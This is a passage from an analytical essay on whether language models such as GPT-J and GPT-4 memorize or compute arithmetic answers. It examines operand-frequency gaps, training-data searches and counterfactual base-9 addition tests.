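### A solver that ignores frequency

A hypothetical solver can show how large a gap these differences could produce. It multiplies correctly if at least one operand is at most 10 or a multiple of 10, and is wrong otherwise. It has no information about how often any number occurs. Its first operands range from 0 to 99 and its second operands from 1 to 50, as in GPT-J's multiplication test.

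| First operand | How many there are | Second operands with a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 0 to 10, then 20, 30 and so on up to 90 | 19 | All 50 | 100% |
| Hard: every other number below 100 | 81 | 14 (1 to 10, then 20, 30, 40 and 50) | 28% |

The solver gets 19 × 50 + 81 × 14 = 2,084 of the 5,000 problems right, about 42%. If the most frequent tenth of first operands contains only easy numbers and the least frequent tenth only hard ones, its performance gap is 100 − 28 = 72 points. GPT-J, given sixteen solved examples, had 40.9% accuracy and a gap of 73.3 points.

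We made up this rule to show that a gap of this size can come from a solver whose accuracy doesn't depend on frequency. Many other rules would give similar totals, and we don't claim that GPT-J follows this one.

The 72-point gap also depends on the assumption about which numbers fall in each tenth. Small and round numbers plausibly dominate the top tenth, but Razeghi and colleagues plot frequency against accuracy without listing the count for each number, so the published results don't confirm this. Each tenth holds ten numbers, and each exception to the assumption narrows the solver's gap by 7.2 points. With eight easy numbers in the top tenth and one in the bottom tenth, the gap would be about 50 points.

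The solver's gap could be larger if we measured the frequency of operand pairs instead of single operands. Every pair is either easy or hard, so if the 500 most frequent pairs were all easy and the 500 least frequent were all hard, the gap would be 100 points. GPT-J's gap was also larger for pairs than for single operands, and larger still for an operand plus the answer. Since a solver with no stored products could show such an increase, the increase doesn't prove that GPT-J stored products.

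### Why 24 and 23 are harder to explain

The invented solver doesn't reproduce the gap between 24 and 23, the example at the center of the original result. It gets 28% of problems right for each, because both are hard numbers. GPT-J, given two solved examples, was over 20 percentage points more accurate on 24 than on 23. Size can't explain that difference because the numbers are consecutive, and roundness can't because neither is a multiple of 10.

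Long multiplication would, if anything, be easier with 23 than with 24, because 24 requires slightly more carrying. Multiplying a digit by 3 gives ten or more for six of the ten digits, compared with seven when multiplying by 4.

But 24 has advantages that don't depend on frequency. All its products are even, so a model that has to guess the last digit has five options instead of ten. More of its products also end in 0. Suppose the solver also gets every answer ending in 0 right. It then gains 24 × 15, 24 × 25, 24 × 35 and 24 × 45, and its accuracy on 24 rises to 36%. It gains nothing on 23, because 23 × *n* ends in 0 only when *n* is a multiple of 10, and it already got those right. This accounts for 8 of the more than 20 points.

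Frequency could plausibly explain the rest, but the researchers chose this single pair as an illustration, and a fair test would use every pair of similar numbers. Even if frequency is the cause, the pair doesn't show that GPT-J stored the products of 24, because the count also includes every use of 24 unrelated to multiplication, such as in a shop's opening hours.

### Frequent items can need less memorizing

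The claim that GPT-J memorized its answers is stronger than the claim that it didn't compute them, and frequency may not reliably predict which items a model memorizes. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial language whose grammar they controlled. They tracked a common string, a less common one and a rare one, and for each string they also trained the model without it.

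By the simplest measure, a model has memorized a string once it predicts the string well enough. On that measure, the model memorized the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The order reversed when Ghosh and colleagues counted a string as memorized only once the model predicted it better than a model that was not trained on it. The common string then took longest, because it followed rules that many other strings shared, and the model could learn to predict it from those strings.

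Arithmetic may be similar. A model that has never seen 20 × 10 could probably work it out from other products of round numbers. Feldman's definition also compares training with and without an example, so by that definition a high score on such problems is weak evidence of storage. But the parallel is imperfect. In the artificial language, what makes a string frequent also makes it predictable, whereas 24 is frequent partly because days have 24 hours, which doesn't make its products easier to infer.

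A model may also compute and memorize at once. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small networks to fill in a table by a fixed rule. They attached to each answer four random binary digits, which the networks could only memorize. Early in training, accuracy on the training tables roughly equaled accuracy on new tables plus accuracy on the random digits. Lee and No take this to suggest that rule learning and memorization both contributed. The task was comparing strings of letters, not multiplication, but the result is a reason to doubt any argument that assumes a model must either compute or memorize, but not both.

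### Searching for the exact problem

A more direct check for stored answers is to search the training data for the test problems. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3 and found 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a similar search for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a recent member of the OLMo family. He searched about 2.6 million records of its post-training data, the material that developers use after pretraining to make a model follow instructions and reason better. The test had 98 different additions at each of three lengths:

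| Digits in the problem | Equations in the test | Equations found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 76 |
| 4 | 98 | 1 |
| 6 | 98 | 0 |

The only four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000. One would expect matches to be rarer with longer operands, since there are many more possible problems.

Dalton's accuracy figures make it unlikely that the model recalled the answers to the longer sums from this data. After the first stage of post-training, the model got 303 of 383 problems (79.1%) right when the prompt asked for only the answer. Only 128 of the problems had two digits, so even if the model got all of those right, it must also have solved at least 175 of the 255 longer ones. Dalton did not search the pretraining data, though, so some of the longer sums could have appeared there.

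A frequency gap shows which numbers the model handles well, while a search of the training data for a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414 shows whether the model could have recalled the answer. If the problem never appeared in any of the training data, the model can't have stored its answer, however frequent the operands are. It could still solve the problem with partial rules that happen to work best for common numbers. Even if the problem did appear, the model might compute the answer instead of recalling it.

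Low overlap and a frequency gap can therefore occur together. OpenAI's search makes it unlikely that GPT-3 memorized its answers to three-digit sums, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 would be equally accurate on rare and common operands. For two-digit sums, the overlap is so high that a search can't rule out memorization.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Even if a sum appears in the training data, the model may not have relied on it. Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 20 two-step arithmetic questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They searched part of those documents and, for 13 of the questions, found some that contained the answer to a step but were not among the 500 most influential. For one question, they found the full answer in documents outside the top 500.

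Across all the mathematical questions, which also included finding the slope of a line, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the 35-billion-parameter one. Even when it did appear, its steps were spread across separate documents. For example, one might contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21.

A document that helped with one question tended to help with others that used the same procedure on different numbers. To check that similar wording didn't cause this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and for these the pattern mostly disappeared. The influential documents were often examples of similar arithmetic on other numbers. If a model learns to calculate from such examples, it could have a frequency gap because its training included more examples with some numbers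 than with others.

The main weakness is that the 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining text, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. But their models also wrote out their steps, while GPT-J answered directly, and a model might calculate when it writes out steps but recall when it answers directly.

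*Generalization v.s. Memorization* used a method that needs less computation and covers the whole pretraining text. The researchers matched phrases in a question with related phrases in its answer, counted how often each pair occurred in the same document, and compared those counts with the probabilities the model assigned. The correlation was significant for trivia questions, at more than 0.35 for three-word phrases. They found no significant correlation in either Pythia or OLMo for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

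They also rewrote the prompt's instructions in two ways, one closer to the pretraining text and one further from it. An instruction-following version of OLMo got 29% of trivia questions right with the familiar wording and 10% with the unfamiliar wording. On GSM8K, it did slightly better with the unfamiliar wording, scoring 7.9% compared with 6.3%.

The Pythia models' results on word problems are only weak evidence about bare arithmetic. The models solved less than 5% of the problems, so there were few successful calculations to explain, and a model can fail a word problem before it does any arithmetic. A correlation between phrases could also fail to detect that a model recalled 6 × 7 = 42 within an otherwise original solution.

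### Holding everything else constant

The simplest way to separate frequency from the other explanations is to compare operands that are alike in most ways except frequency. For example, 24 and 26 are both even, close in size and not multiples of 10. If GPT-J did better on the more frequent number in most pairs like this, size and roundness could not explain the difference.

For addition, researchers can match the problems even more closely. For example, 27 + 62 and 26 + 63 both equal 89, and neither requires a carry. Dalton produced 1,084 such rewrites of his test problems to check for recall of particular equations. Each rewrite kept the original result and the carries in each column. Sorting rewrites like these by operand frequency would test for a frequency effect while holding the result and carries fixed.

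Regression does the same thing statistically, using all the problems instead of a few good matches. A suitable model would be:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log f + \beta_2 d + \beta_3 r + \beta_4 t$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *f* is the frequency of the first operand, *d* is the number of digits in the answer, *r* is 1 if either operand is round and 0 otherwise, and *t* is the number of tokens in the answer. The coefficient β₁ measures how accuracy changes with frequency among problems with the same *d*, *r* and *t*. If size, roundness and tokenization explain the whole gap, β₁ should be close to zero.

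The regression only works if the data include enough common large numbers and rare small ones. If almost every frequent operand is small, there are few comparable problems from which to estimate β₁, so the estimate will be uncertain. The regression also can't correct for variables the researchers leave out, such as whether the operand is even.

A training experiment avoids both problems by changing the frequency directly. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) did this for grammar. The researchers had found that BERT, an earlier Google language model, made fewer mistakes on more frequent verb forms. But a form that is frequent overall also tends to be frequent relative to its alternative, such as "walks" relative to "walk", so they couldn't tell which kind of frequency mattered. They chose 60 verbs, removed the text containing them from the training data and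 added it back in controlled amounts. In one set of runs, they kept singular and plural forms equally common and varied only how often the verbs appeared. Razeghi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that frequency helps determine whether a model learns a rule for a particular verb.

A full training run isn't always necessary. In the pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues, changing the text for only the last 7% of training had an effect. Using this method on numbers would take more care, because replacing 24 with 23 throughout the text would turn "24 × 2 = 48" into a false statement. Deleting or adding whole passages would be safer.

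Researchers could also separate the effect of stored answers from that of practice with a number by training one model without many of the dates, prices and opening hours that contain 24, and another without some of the solved multiplications that contain it. If the first model were less accurate on multiplications by 24 than a model trained on all the data, missing stored products could not be the reason. If the second model were less accurate only on the removed problems, and not on other multiplications by 24, that would be strong evidence that the model trained on all the data was recalling those answers.

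A search found no study that varies only the frequency of operands and then measures a language model's arithmetic. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could support a small study of this kind. The software trains models further on the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers, holds back 24 of the sums for testing and lets researchers change how often each example repeats. The manual lists tokenization and pretraining frequency as confounds and reports no results.

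The closest experiment used a different operation, the greatest common divisor. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small networks to find the largest number that divides two others, and varied how often operands of different sizes appeared in training. The networks learned faster and performed better with a log-uniform distribution, in which numbers from 10 to 100 are as common in total as numbers from 100 to 1,000. Charton suggests that this may extend to other arithmetic tasks. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making a single number more common, because the change affected the whole range of operands and training also included more easy problems. But it shows that operand frequency in training can affect how well a network learns to calculate, which is one way a frequency gap can arise without stored answers.

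## Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

Razeghi and colleagues kept the task fixed and compared common operands with rare ones. Wu and colleagues instead kept the procedure fixed and changed the number base in which the model had to apply it. This change should cause errors only if the model's procedure is tied to base 10.

Addition was one of 11 tasks they altered this way. In another, models had to predict what a program would print in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Across the tasks, models did substantially worse under the changed conditions, though usually better than chance.

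### A task and a world

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function:

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

*X* is the set of possible inputs and *Y* is the set of possible outputs. The subscript *w* stands for a "world", meaning the conditions that determine which output is correct. In their arithmetic task, *f* is addition, the input *x* is a written problem such as 57 + 36, and *w* is the number base. The same problem has a different correct answer in each of the five worlds they used:

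| World (*w*) | Digits | Correct answer to 57 + 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Base 8 | 0 to 7 | 115 |
| Base 9 | 0 to 8 | 104 |
| Base 10 | 0 to 9 | 93 |
| Base 11 | 0 to 9 and A | 92 |
| Base 16 | 0 to 9 and A to F | 8D |

Letters stand for the values from ten upward. In base 16, 7 + 6 is thirteen, which is less than sixteen, so the right column is D and nothing carries.

Wu and colleagues call base 10 the default world and the other four bases counterfactual. A counterfactual base only has to be less common than base 10. They point out that base-9 addition is not a new idea and may well appear in the training text.

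They write the model's own answer as:

$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

Here *P*<sub>LM</sub> is the probability that the language model assigns to a possible answer *y*′. One part of the prompt gives the problem and the other gives the base. *h* is the answer with the highest probability. Accuracy in base 9 is the share of problems for which *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) equals *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) when *w* is base 9.

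In this notation, most tests of generalization keep *w* fixed and try new values of *x*, which works only if the researchers know that those problems were not in the training text. Wu and colleagues change *w* instead, so they can test a model without searching its training text. However, they must also assume that the task is about equally hard in both worlds. The next section examines whether that holds for bases 9 and 10.

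### Models, prompts and problems

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four models are now several generations old. Wu and colleagues also tried openly released models but found that these followed instructions too poorly to test. The researchers therefore had no access to the training text of any model in the study and could not count how often each base appeared in it.

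The prompt described the model as a mathematician, named the base, listed its digits and asked for a sum, with no solved examples. One version also included an instruction to think step by step. The results in this section come from the version without that instruction, the study's closest match to a direct-answer condition, although the model could still write out steps.

For each base, the researchers drew 1,000 random two-digit additions. Outside base 10, they kept only problems whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. This excludes sums like 12 + 34, which a model would get right even if it ignored the instruction to use base 9.

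Without this filter, a model that always answered in base 10 would score about 24% on two-digit addition in base 9, instead of zero. Base 9 has 72 two-digit numbers, which form 5,184 ordered pairs. The base-9 and base-10 answers agree exactly when neither column carries in base 9, which is true of 1,260 pairs, or 24%.

In bases 8 and 9, the filter also leaves only problems that require at least one carry, while about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 10 require none.

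Other researchers have since used the same kind of problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes base-9 addition in a set of difficult cases for models that judge other models' answers. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a dataset with the same five bases, including the base-16 problem EC + DD = 1C9.

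### Did the model understand the base?

A model could fail at base-9 addition because it missed or misunderstood the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave each model the simpler task of naming the next number in the same base. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, and the number after 88 is 100.

Each base had 200 of these questions. Half used the 100 smallest numbers ending in the base's highest digit, such as 8, 18 and 28 in base 9, so the model has to carry. The other half used the 100 smallest numbers ending in 0, so it must not carry. The second half detects a model that has learned to carry whenever it sees an unfamiliar base.

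Because half the questions require a carry and half don't, a model that ignores the instruction and counts in base 10 will score 50%. It will give 19 as the number after 18, which is wrong in base 9, and 21 as the number after 20, which is right. A model that always carries will also score 50%. In base 9, only a score well above 50% is evidence that the model understood the base.

A high score still doesn't show that the model understood the base well enough to add in it. Wu and colleagues say they relied on intuition to design a task simpler than addition. The prompt for that task also included an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers before answering, while the addition prompt included no similar help.

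### Four models with nearly perfect base-10 scores

All the figures below are percentages. "Check" is the score on the next-number questions.

| Model and task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, addition | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
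| GPT-3.5, check | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3, addition | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude 1.3, check | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2, addition | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2, check | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both got every base-10 problem right, but GPT-4 was about ten times as accurate in base 8. Their base-10 scores therefore did not indicate which model could add in another base.

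Misunderstanding the base cannot explain most of GPT-4's errors in base 9. It got 20 of the 200 next-number questions wrong. Even if all 20 errors were on numbers ending in 8, it carried correctly 80% of the time. A model that made each carry correctly with that probability, and made no other mistakes, would get at least 64% of two-digit sums right, whereas GPT-4 got 23.4% right.

The gap is wider for GPT-3.5 in base 8. It scored 96.5% on the check, which shows it could count in that base, but only 8.3% on addition. PaLM-2's results in base 16 are similar.

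In base 9, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 scored close to zero on addition. Their check scores were 47.5% and 53.5%, about what we would expect from a model that ignored the instruction and kept using base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low check score confounds the comparison. They argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy still strongly suggests a procedure tied to base 10, and that failing the check in base 9 while passing it in base 10 is itself a sign of overfitting, or learning the usual condition too specifically. That may be so, but if the models kept using base 10, their failures reveal little about how they add in base 9.

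GPT-4 must have been able to do some base-9 addition to get 234 problems (23.4%) right. The filter had removed every problem that a base-10 answer would get right, and guessing at random among the possible sums would succeed less than 1% of the time.

### Common bases and nearby bases

All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. This is surprising if we expect a model to do best in the bases most like base 10, because bases 9 and 11 are the closest to 10 and base 16 has six unfamiliar digits.

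Base-9 answers are also closer than base-8 answers to the base-10 ones. For example, 57 + 36 is 93 in base 10, 104 in base 9 and 115 in base 8. Read as ordinary numbers, the base-9 answer is 11 higher than the base-10 answer, and the base-8 answer is 22 higher. Across all the two-digit problems in the test, the difference is always 1, 10 or 11 for base 9 and 2, 20 or 22 for base 8. GPT-4 nevertheless got 82.3% right in base 8.

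Wu and colleagues think the models did better in bases 8 and 16 because those bases are more common in the training text. Programmers write file permissions in base 8 and memory addresses in base 16, for example, but hardly anyone has a practical use for base 9 or 11. The researchers call this a "memorization-like effect".

They did not count the bases in any training text, so this is a plausible guess about exposure. The comparison between bases 8 and 9 supports it best. Neither base uses letters, and after the filter every problem in both requires a carry. Yet GPT-4's accuracy was 59 points higher in base 8, and Claude's was 22 points higher. GPT-3.5's difference of 1.7 points is small enough to be chance.

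The filter makes bases 11 and 16 harder to compare. Problems containing letters have no base-10 answer, so they may all pass it. If they do, about 22% of the base-16 problems require no carry, compared with 10% of those in base 11. The larger share of easy problems could explain some of the advantage in base 16, but probably not the whole gap between PaLM-2's scores of 23.4% in base 16 and 3.4% in base 11.

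We also can't tell from exposure what the models learned. GPT-4 may have stored some base-8 sums, or it may have had enough practice to learn a procedure for base 8. Operand frequency is ambiguous in the same way.

How common a variant is does not always matter more than how similar it is to the standard version. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for chord fingerings on retuned guitars. It did best on drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, but its accuracy on the other tunings generally fell as they differed more from standard tuning.

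### A common formula and a rare one

*Embers of Autoregression* includes a comparison between a common calculation and a rare one that never leaves base 10. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply one of two formulas to a number:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{9}{5}x + 32 \qquad\qquad g(x) = \tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$$

The formula (9/5)x + 32 appears often in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. Both require one multiplication by a fraction and one addition. For an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula, but with the rare one it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

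Over the whole test, GPT-4 got 33% right with the common formula and none with the rare one. Using the same inputs for both formulas meant that the answers differed, and the common formula might have produced answers that were easier for a model to write. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the answers were the same and the inputs differed:

| Model | Common formula | Rare formula |
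|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0% |

A reliable procedure for base-10 multiplication and addition would handle both formulas, so this comparison, unlike a change of base, does not penalize a model that can compute only in base 10. GPT-4's failure on the rare formula therefore shows that its ability is limited even in base 10.

However, models may have done better on the common formula because they had memorized some answers. Text written for an international audience often gives a temperature in both units, so a model can learn that 20°C is 68°F without calculating. The gap could come from recalling particular conversions, practice with the formula, or both.

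The strongest evidence in *Embers of Autoregression* that exposure matters comes from tasks for which the researchers did count examples. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Someone who can shift letters by one or three places can also shift them by two, just as someone who can carry in base 8 or 10 can carry in base 9.

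The ranking was not perfect, because GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than with 1 or 3, even though 13 was the most common. But a smaller difference in frequency went with a smaller difference in accuracy. The web text mentioned alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, descending order was only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%.

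*Embers of Autoregression* presents the result of Wu and colleagues as a special case of a broader pattern, in which models do better on tasks that people write about more. Models also do better on the linear formula that people write about more, even though no linear formula is a default the way base 10 is.

### Reasoning and reciting on a continuum

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gap between default and counterfactual accuracy comes from overfitting to the default version of each task. Although their paper is titled "Reasoning or Reciting?", they see the two as lying on a continuum and think both can occur in the same model, so they don't conclude that the models merely recite.

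One reason is that models usually kept some ability under the changed conditions. Another is that accuracy in the two conditions tended to move together. Models that were better at the default version of a task were usually better at the counterfactual one, and within a task, harder problems lowered accuracy in both. For example, GPT-4's accuracy fell in both conditions when it had to add longer numbers. There would be no reason to expect these patterns if default and counterfactual performance had nothing in common.

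They therefore think that ordinary benchmarks remain useful, since a score under default conditions can be a good guide to performance under other conditions. Two-digit addition is a poor example of this because the base-10 scores all lie between 98.7% and 100%, too close together to predict base-8 scores that range from 6.4% to 82.3%.

The word "continuum" could describe at least two situations. GPT-4 might have a single procedure that takes the base into account but often makes mistakes, especially in bases it has practiced less. Or it might have separate abilities, such as a good procedure for base 8, a weaker one for base 16 and a few rules that happen to work in base 9. Either could produce scores of 82.3%, 63.0% and 23.4%. To tell them apart, we would need to see which problems GPT-4 got wrong and what it answered. For example, its wrong answers in base 9 might usually be the base-10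 answer, or they might be the base-9 answer with one carry missing.

The scores rule out the simplest version of a base-general procedure, because changing the base setting from eight to nine should not by itself lower a model's score by 59 percentage points. If GPT-4 had such a procedure, something else must have made it much less reliable in base 9.

### Learning base 19 from 1,000 sums

A model that can't add in an unfamiliar base when first asked might still have learned something in pretraining that helps it learn that base. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested this in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, two years before Wu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, continuing its training on examples of one task.

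They chose bases 2, 3, 10 and 19. They expected the pretraining text to contain some base-2 addition but few if any sums in base 19. If T5's ability came from sums in that text, it should have had trouble learning the rarer bases.

For each base, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 additions of numbers equivalent to 15 decimal digits, going through the examples 100 times. They repeated this with five different sets of examples. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size without pretraining.

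| Base | Accuracy after pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 19 | 97.6% | 0% |

Stored answers can't explain these scores, because there are about 10³⁰ ordered pairs of 15-digit numbers and the model was trained on 1,000 examples. The input format made the addition procedure easier to learn. Nogueira and colleagues labeled each digit with its position, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", and the model wrote its answer starting from the rightmost digit. At each step it had to add only two digits and any carry.

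They conclude that pretraining helps in ways other than "simple memorization", since the model probably had not seen many sums in base 3 or base 19. The results in the other bases count against rarity as the explanation for the small drop in base 19, because the model was slightly less accurate in base 10, by far the most common of the four, than in base 3.

The number of digits in each base fits the results better. The model may have made more errors in base 19 because it had less practice with each pair of digits during fine-tuning. Base 19 has 19 × 19 = 361 possible pairs, and a number equivalent to 15 decimal digits takes about 12 digits to write, so the 1,000 training sums contained at most about 12,000 columns, or about 33 examples of each pair. In base 10, the same calculation gives up to 150 examples of each of 100 pairs. In base 3, there are only nine pairs to learn.

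T5's 97.6% in base 19 shows that it could learn the base from 1,000 examples. It doesn't show that T5 could have used the base from a description in a prompt, which is what Wu and colleagues tested. Pretraining may also have helped T5 in ways unrelated to arithmetic. The models trained from scratch got no problems right in any base, including base 2, which suggests that 1,000 examples were too few for them to learn the basic skills the task requires, such as lining up matching positions and copying symbols. A model could learn those skills from ordinary prose, and they would be as useful in base 19 as in base 10.

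## Whether failure in base 9 shows that base 10 was memorized

GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9. This shows that its base-10 skill isn't general only if the two tasks are equally hard, GPT-4 understood the instruction to use base 9, and a model with a general procedure for addition would do about as well in either base. Wu and colleagues rely on all three assumptions and designed their next-number questions to check the second. Even if all three hold, the lack of a general skill doesn't show that GPT-4 memorized base 10.

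### A perfect adder that scores zero

A mechanical adding machine with ten positions on each wheel can add any two numbers that fit on its wheels, though it contains no list of sums. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it pushes the next wheel forward by one. Given the base-9 problem 57 + 36, the machine shows 93, but the correct answer is 104. It would score 0% on the base-9 test, because the test excludes every problem that a base-10 answer gets right.

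A printed table of all 8,100 two-digit sums would also score 0%, for the same reason. A low score in base 9 therefore can't distinguish stored answers from a computation that only works in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often rely on "narrow, non-transferable procedures for task-solving". This covers both possibilities, although the adding machine's non-transferable procedure is hardly narrow.

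Longer base-10 sums provide better evidence against a memorized table. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit additions right. There are 81 million such problems, and its training text is very unlikely to have contained most of them. GPT-4 may have recalled single-digit sums such as 7 + 6 = 13 while working through the columns, as people do, but that takes only 100 stored facts and a procedure for combining them.

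### Whether the two tasks are equally hard

The filter made the base-9 problems harder in one respect, because it discarded every problem that requires no carry. The researchers didn't filter the base-10 problems.

A two-digit sum in base 10 needs no carry if the right-hand digits add up to at most 9 and the left-hand digits do too. The right-hand digits run from 0 to 9, and 55 of their 100 pairs meet this condition. The left-hand digits run from 1 to 9, and 36 of their 81 pairs do. The share of problems with no carry is therefore:

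$$\frac{55}{100} \times \frac{36}{81} = \frac{1980}{8100} \approx 24.4\%$$

The other 75.6%, about 756 of the 1,000 test problems, need at least one carry. GPT-4 got all of them right, so removing the easy problems from base 10 would leave its score at 100%. Putting the discarded problems back into base 9 wouldn't close the gap either. They make up 24% of all two-digit base-9 sums, so if GPT-4 got every one right, its score would rise from 23.4% to about 42%.

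The same counting method shows how similar the problems are once we compare only those with a carry:

| Expected share of problems | Base 9, after the filter | Base 10, all problems | Base 10, problems with a carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one carry | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Two carries | 39% | 29% | 39% |
| Three-digit answer | 81% | 60% | 79% |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could call base 9 harder because its sums have more digits on average. Among problems with a carry, that difference is about one percentage point. They also mention that base 11 has an extra digit, which gives 121 pairs of digits instead of the 100 in base 10. By that measure, base 9 is easier than base 10 because it has 81 pairs.

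Tokenization may still make base 9 harder than base 10 for GPT-4, even though column addition on paper works the same way in both. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-4 groups digits in threes, so it receives 57 as a single token. In base 10, the model could work with the quantity fifty-seven directly, without separating the 5 from the 7. In base 9, the same token stands for fifty-two, so the model has to recover the digits or learn a second meaning for the token. This could explain part of the drop, but base 8 has the same problem, and GPT-4 scored 82.3% there.

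Base 9 is also harder for GPT-4 in the sense that the model has probably had less practice with it. But the test is supposed to detect this dependence on practice. If we counted lack of practice as a difference in difficulty, no model whose skill is tied to base 10 could fail a fair test. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But bases 9 and 10 are similar in the number of columns, carries and digits, so difficulty judged that way can't explain a fall of 77 points.

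### What counting in base 9 establishes

GPT-4 named the next base-9 number correctly 90% of the time, well above the 50% expected from counting in base 10, so the prompt got it to use base 9 on most of these questions. The score may understate its accuracy on two-digit numbers, because 91 of the 100 questions that require a carry involve numbers with three or four digits, and some of the errors may come from that extra length.

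But counting involves only a small part of addition. Each step adds 1, so the only pair of digits that carries is 8 + 1. Base-9 addition has 36 pairs that carry, including 7 + 6 = 14. A model could know the order of the base-9 numerals without knowing these sums, just as many children can count to a hundred before they can add.

Someone who can count in base 9 can still work out 7 + 6 by counting six places on from 7: 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14. So the knowledge that the check confirms is enough in principle to do the addition, but only if the model does the counting, and the addition prompt didn't tell it to.

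Wu and colleagues also ran the counting questions and the addition questions separately, so GPT-4 may have used base 9 when asked about counting and slipped back into base 10 when given a familiar sum such as 57 + 36. They accept that ignoring the base would be a failure, but not necessarily a failure at base-9 addition.

GPT-4's wrong answers in base 9 could show whether it was still adding in base 10, because it would then have given the base-10 sum. Wu and colleagues released the models' responses along with their code, so anyone can count how often that happened.

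### Converting to base 10 and back

A model that can add only in base 10 can still solve a base-9 problem by converting it. For 57 + 36, the steps are:

1. Convert the operands to base 10. The first is 5 × 9 + 7 = 52 and the second is 3 × 9 + 6 = 33.
2. Add them in base 10 to get 85.
3. Convert the result to base 9. Since 85 = 1 × 81 + 0 × 9 + 4, the answer is 104.

On this route, a base-9 problem requires a base-10 addition and three conversions. Suppose the addition never fails and each conversion succeeds 62% of the time, independently of the others. The model would then get 0.62³, or about 24%, of problems right, close to GPT-4's score in base 9. If each conversion succeeded 94% of the time, it would get about 83% right, close to GPT-4's score in base 8. These rates are invented to match the results, but they show that a model that adds flawlessly in base 10 could produce both scores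 if it had more practice converting from base 8 than from base 9.

The model can also add 57 and 36 as if they were base-10 numbers, which gives 93, and then correct the result. It adds 1 because the right column sums to at least nine, and 10 because the left column, including the carry, does too. The answer is again 104. This takes fewer steps than converting but more than ordinary addition.

Wu and colleagues discuss this problem for a different task, in which a model has to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, so the unusual key takes two steps. The researchers reply that nothing in their prompt steers the model toward this longer method, so choosing it may itself indicate overfitting to the usual key. The same reply applies to number bases. It supports the claim that the model's skill isn't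 general, but not the claim that the model stored its answers, because converting to base 10, adding and converting back is a computation.

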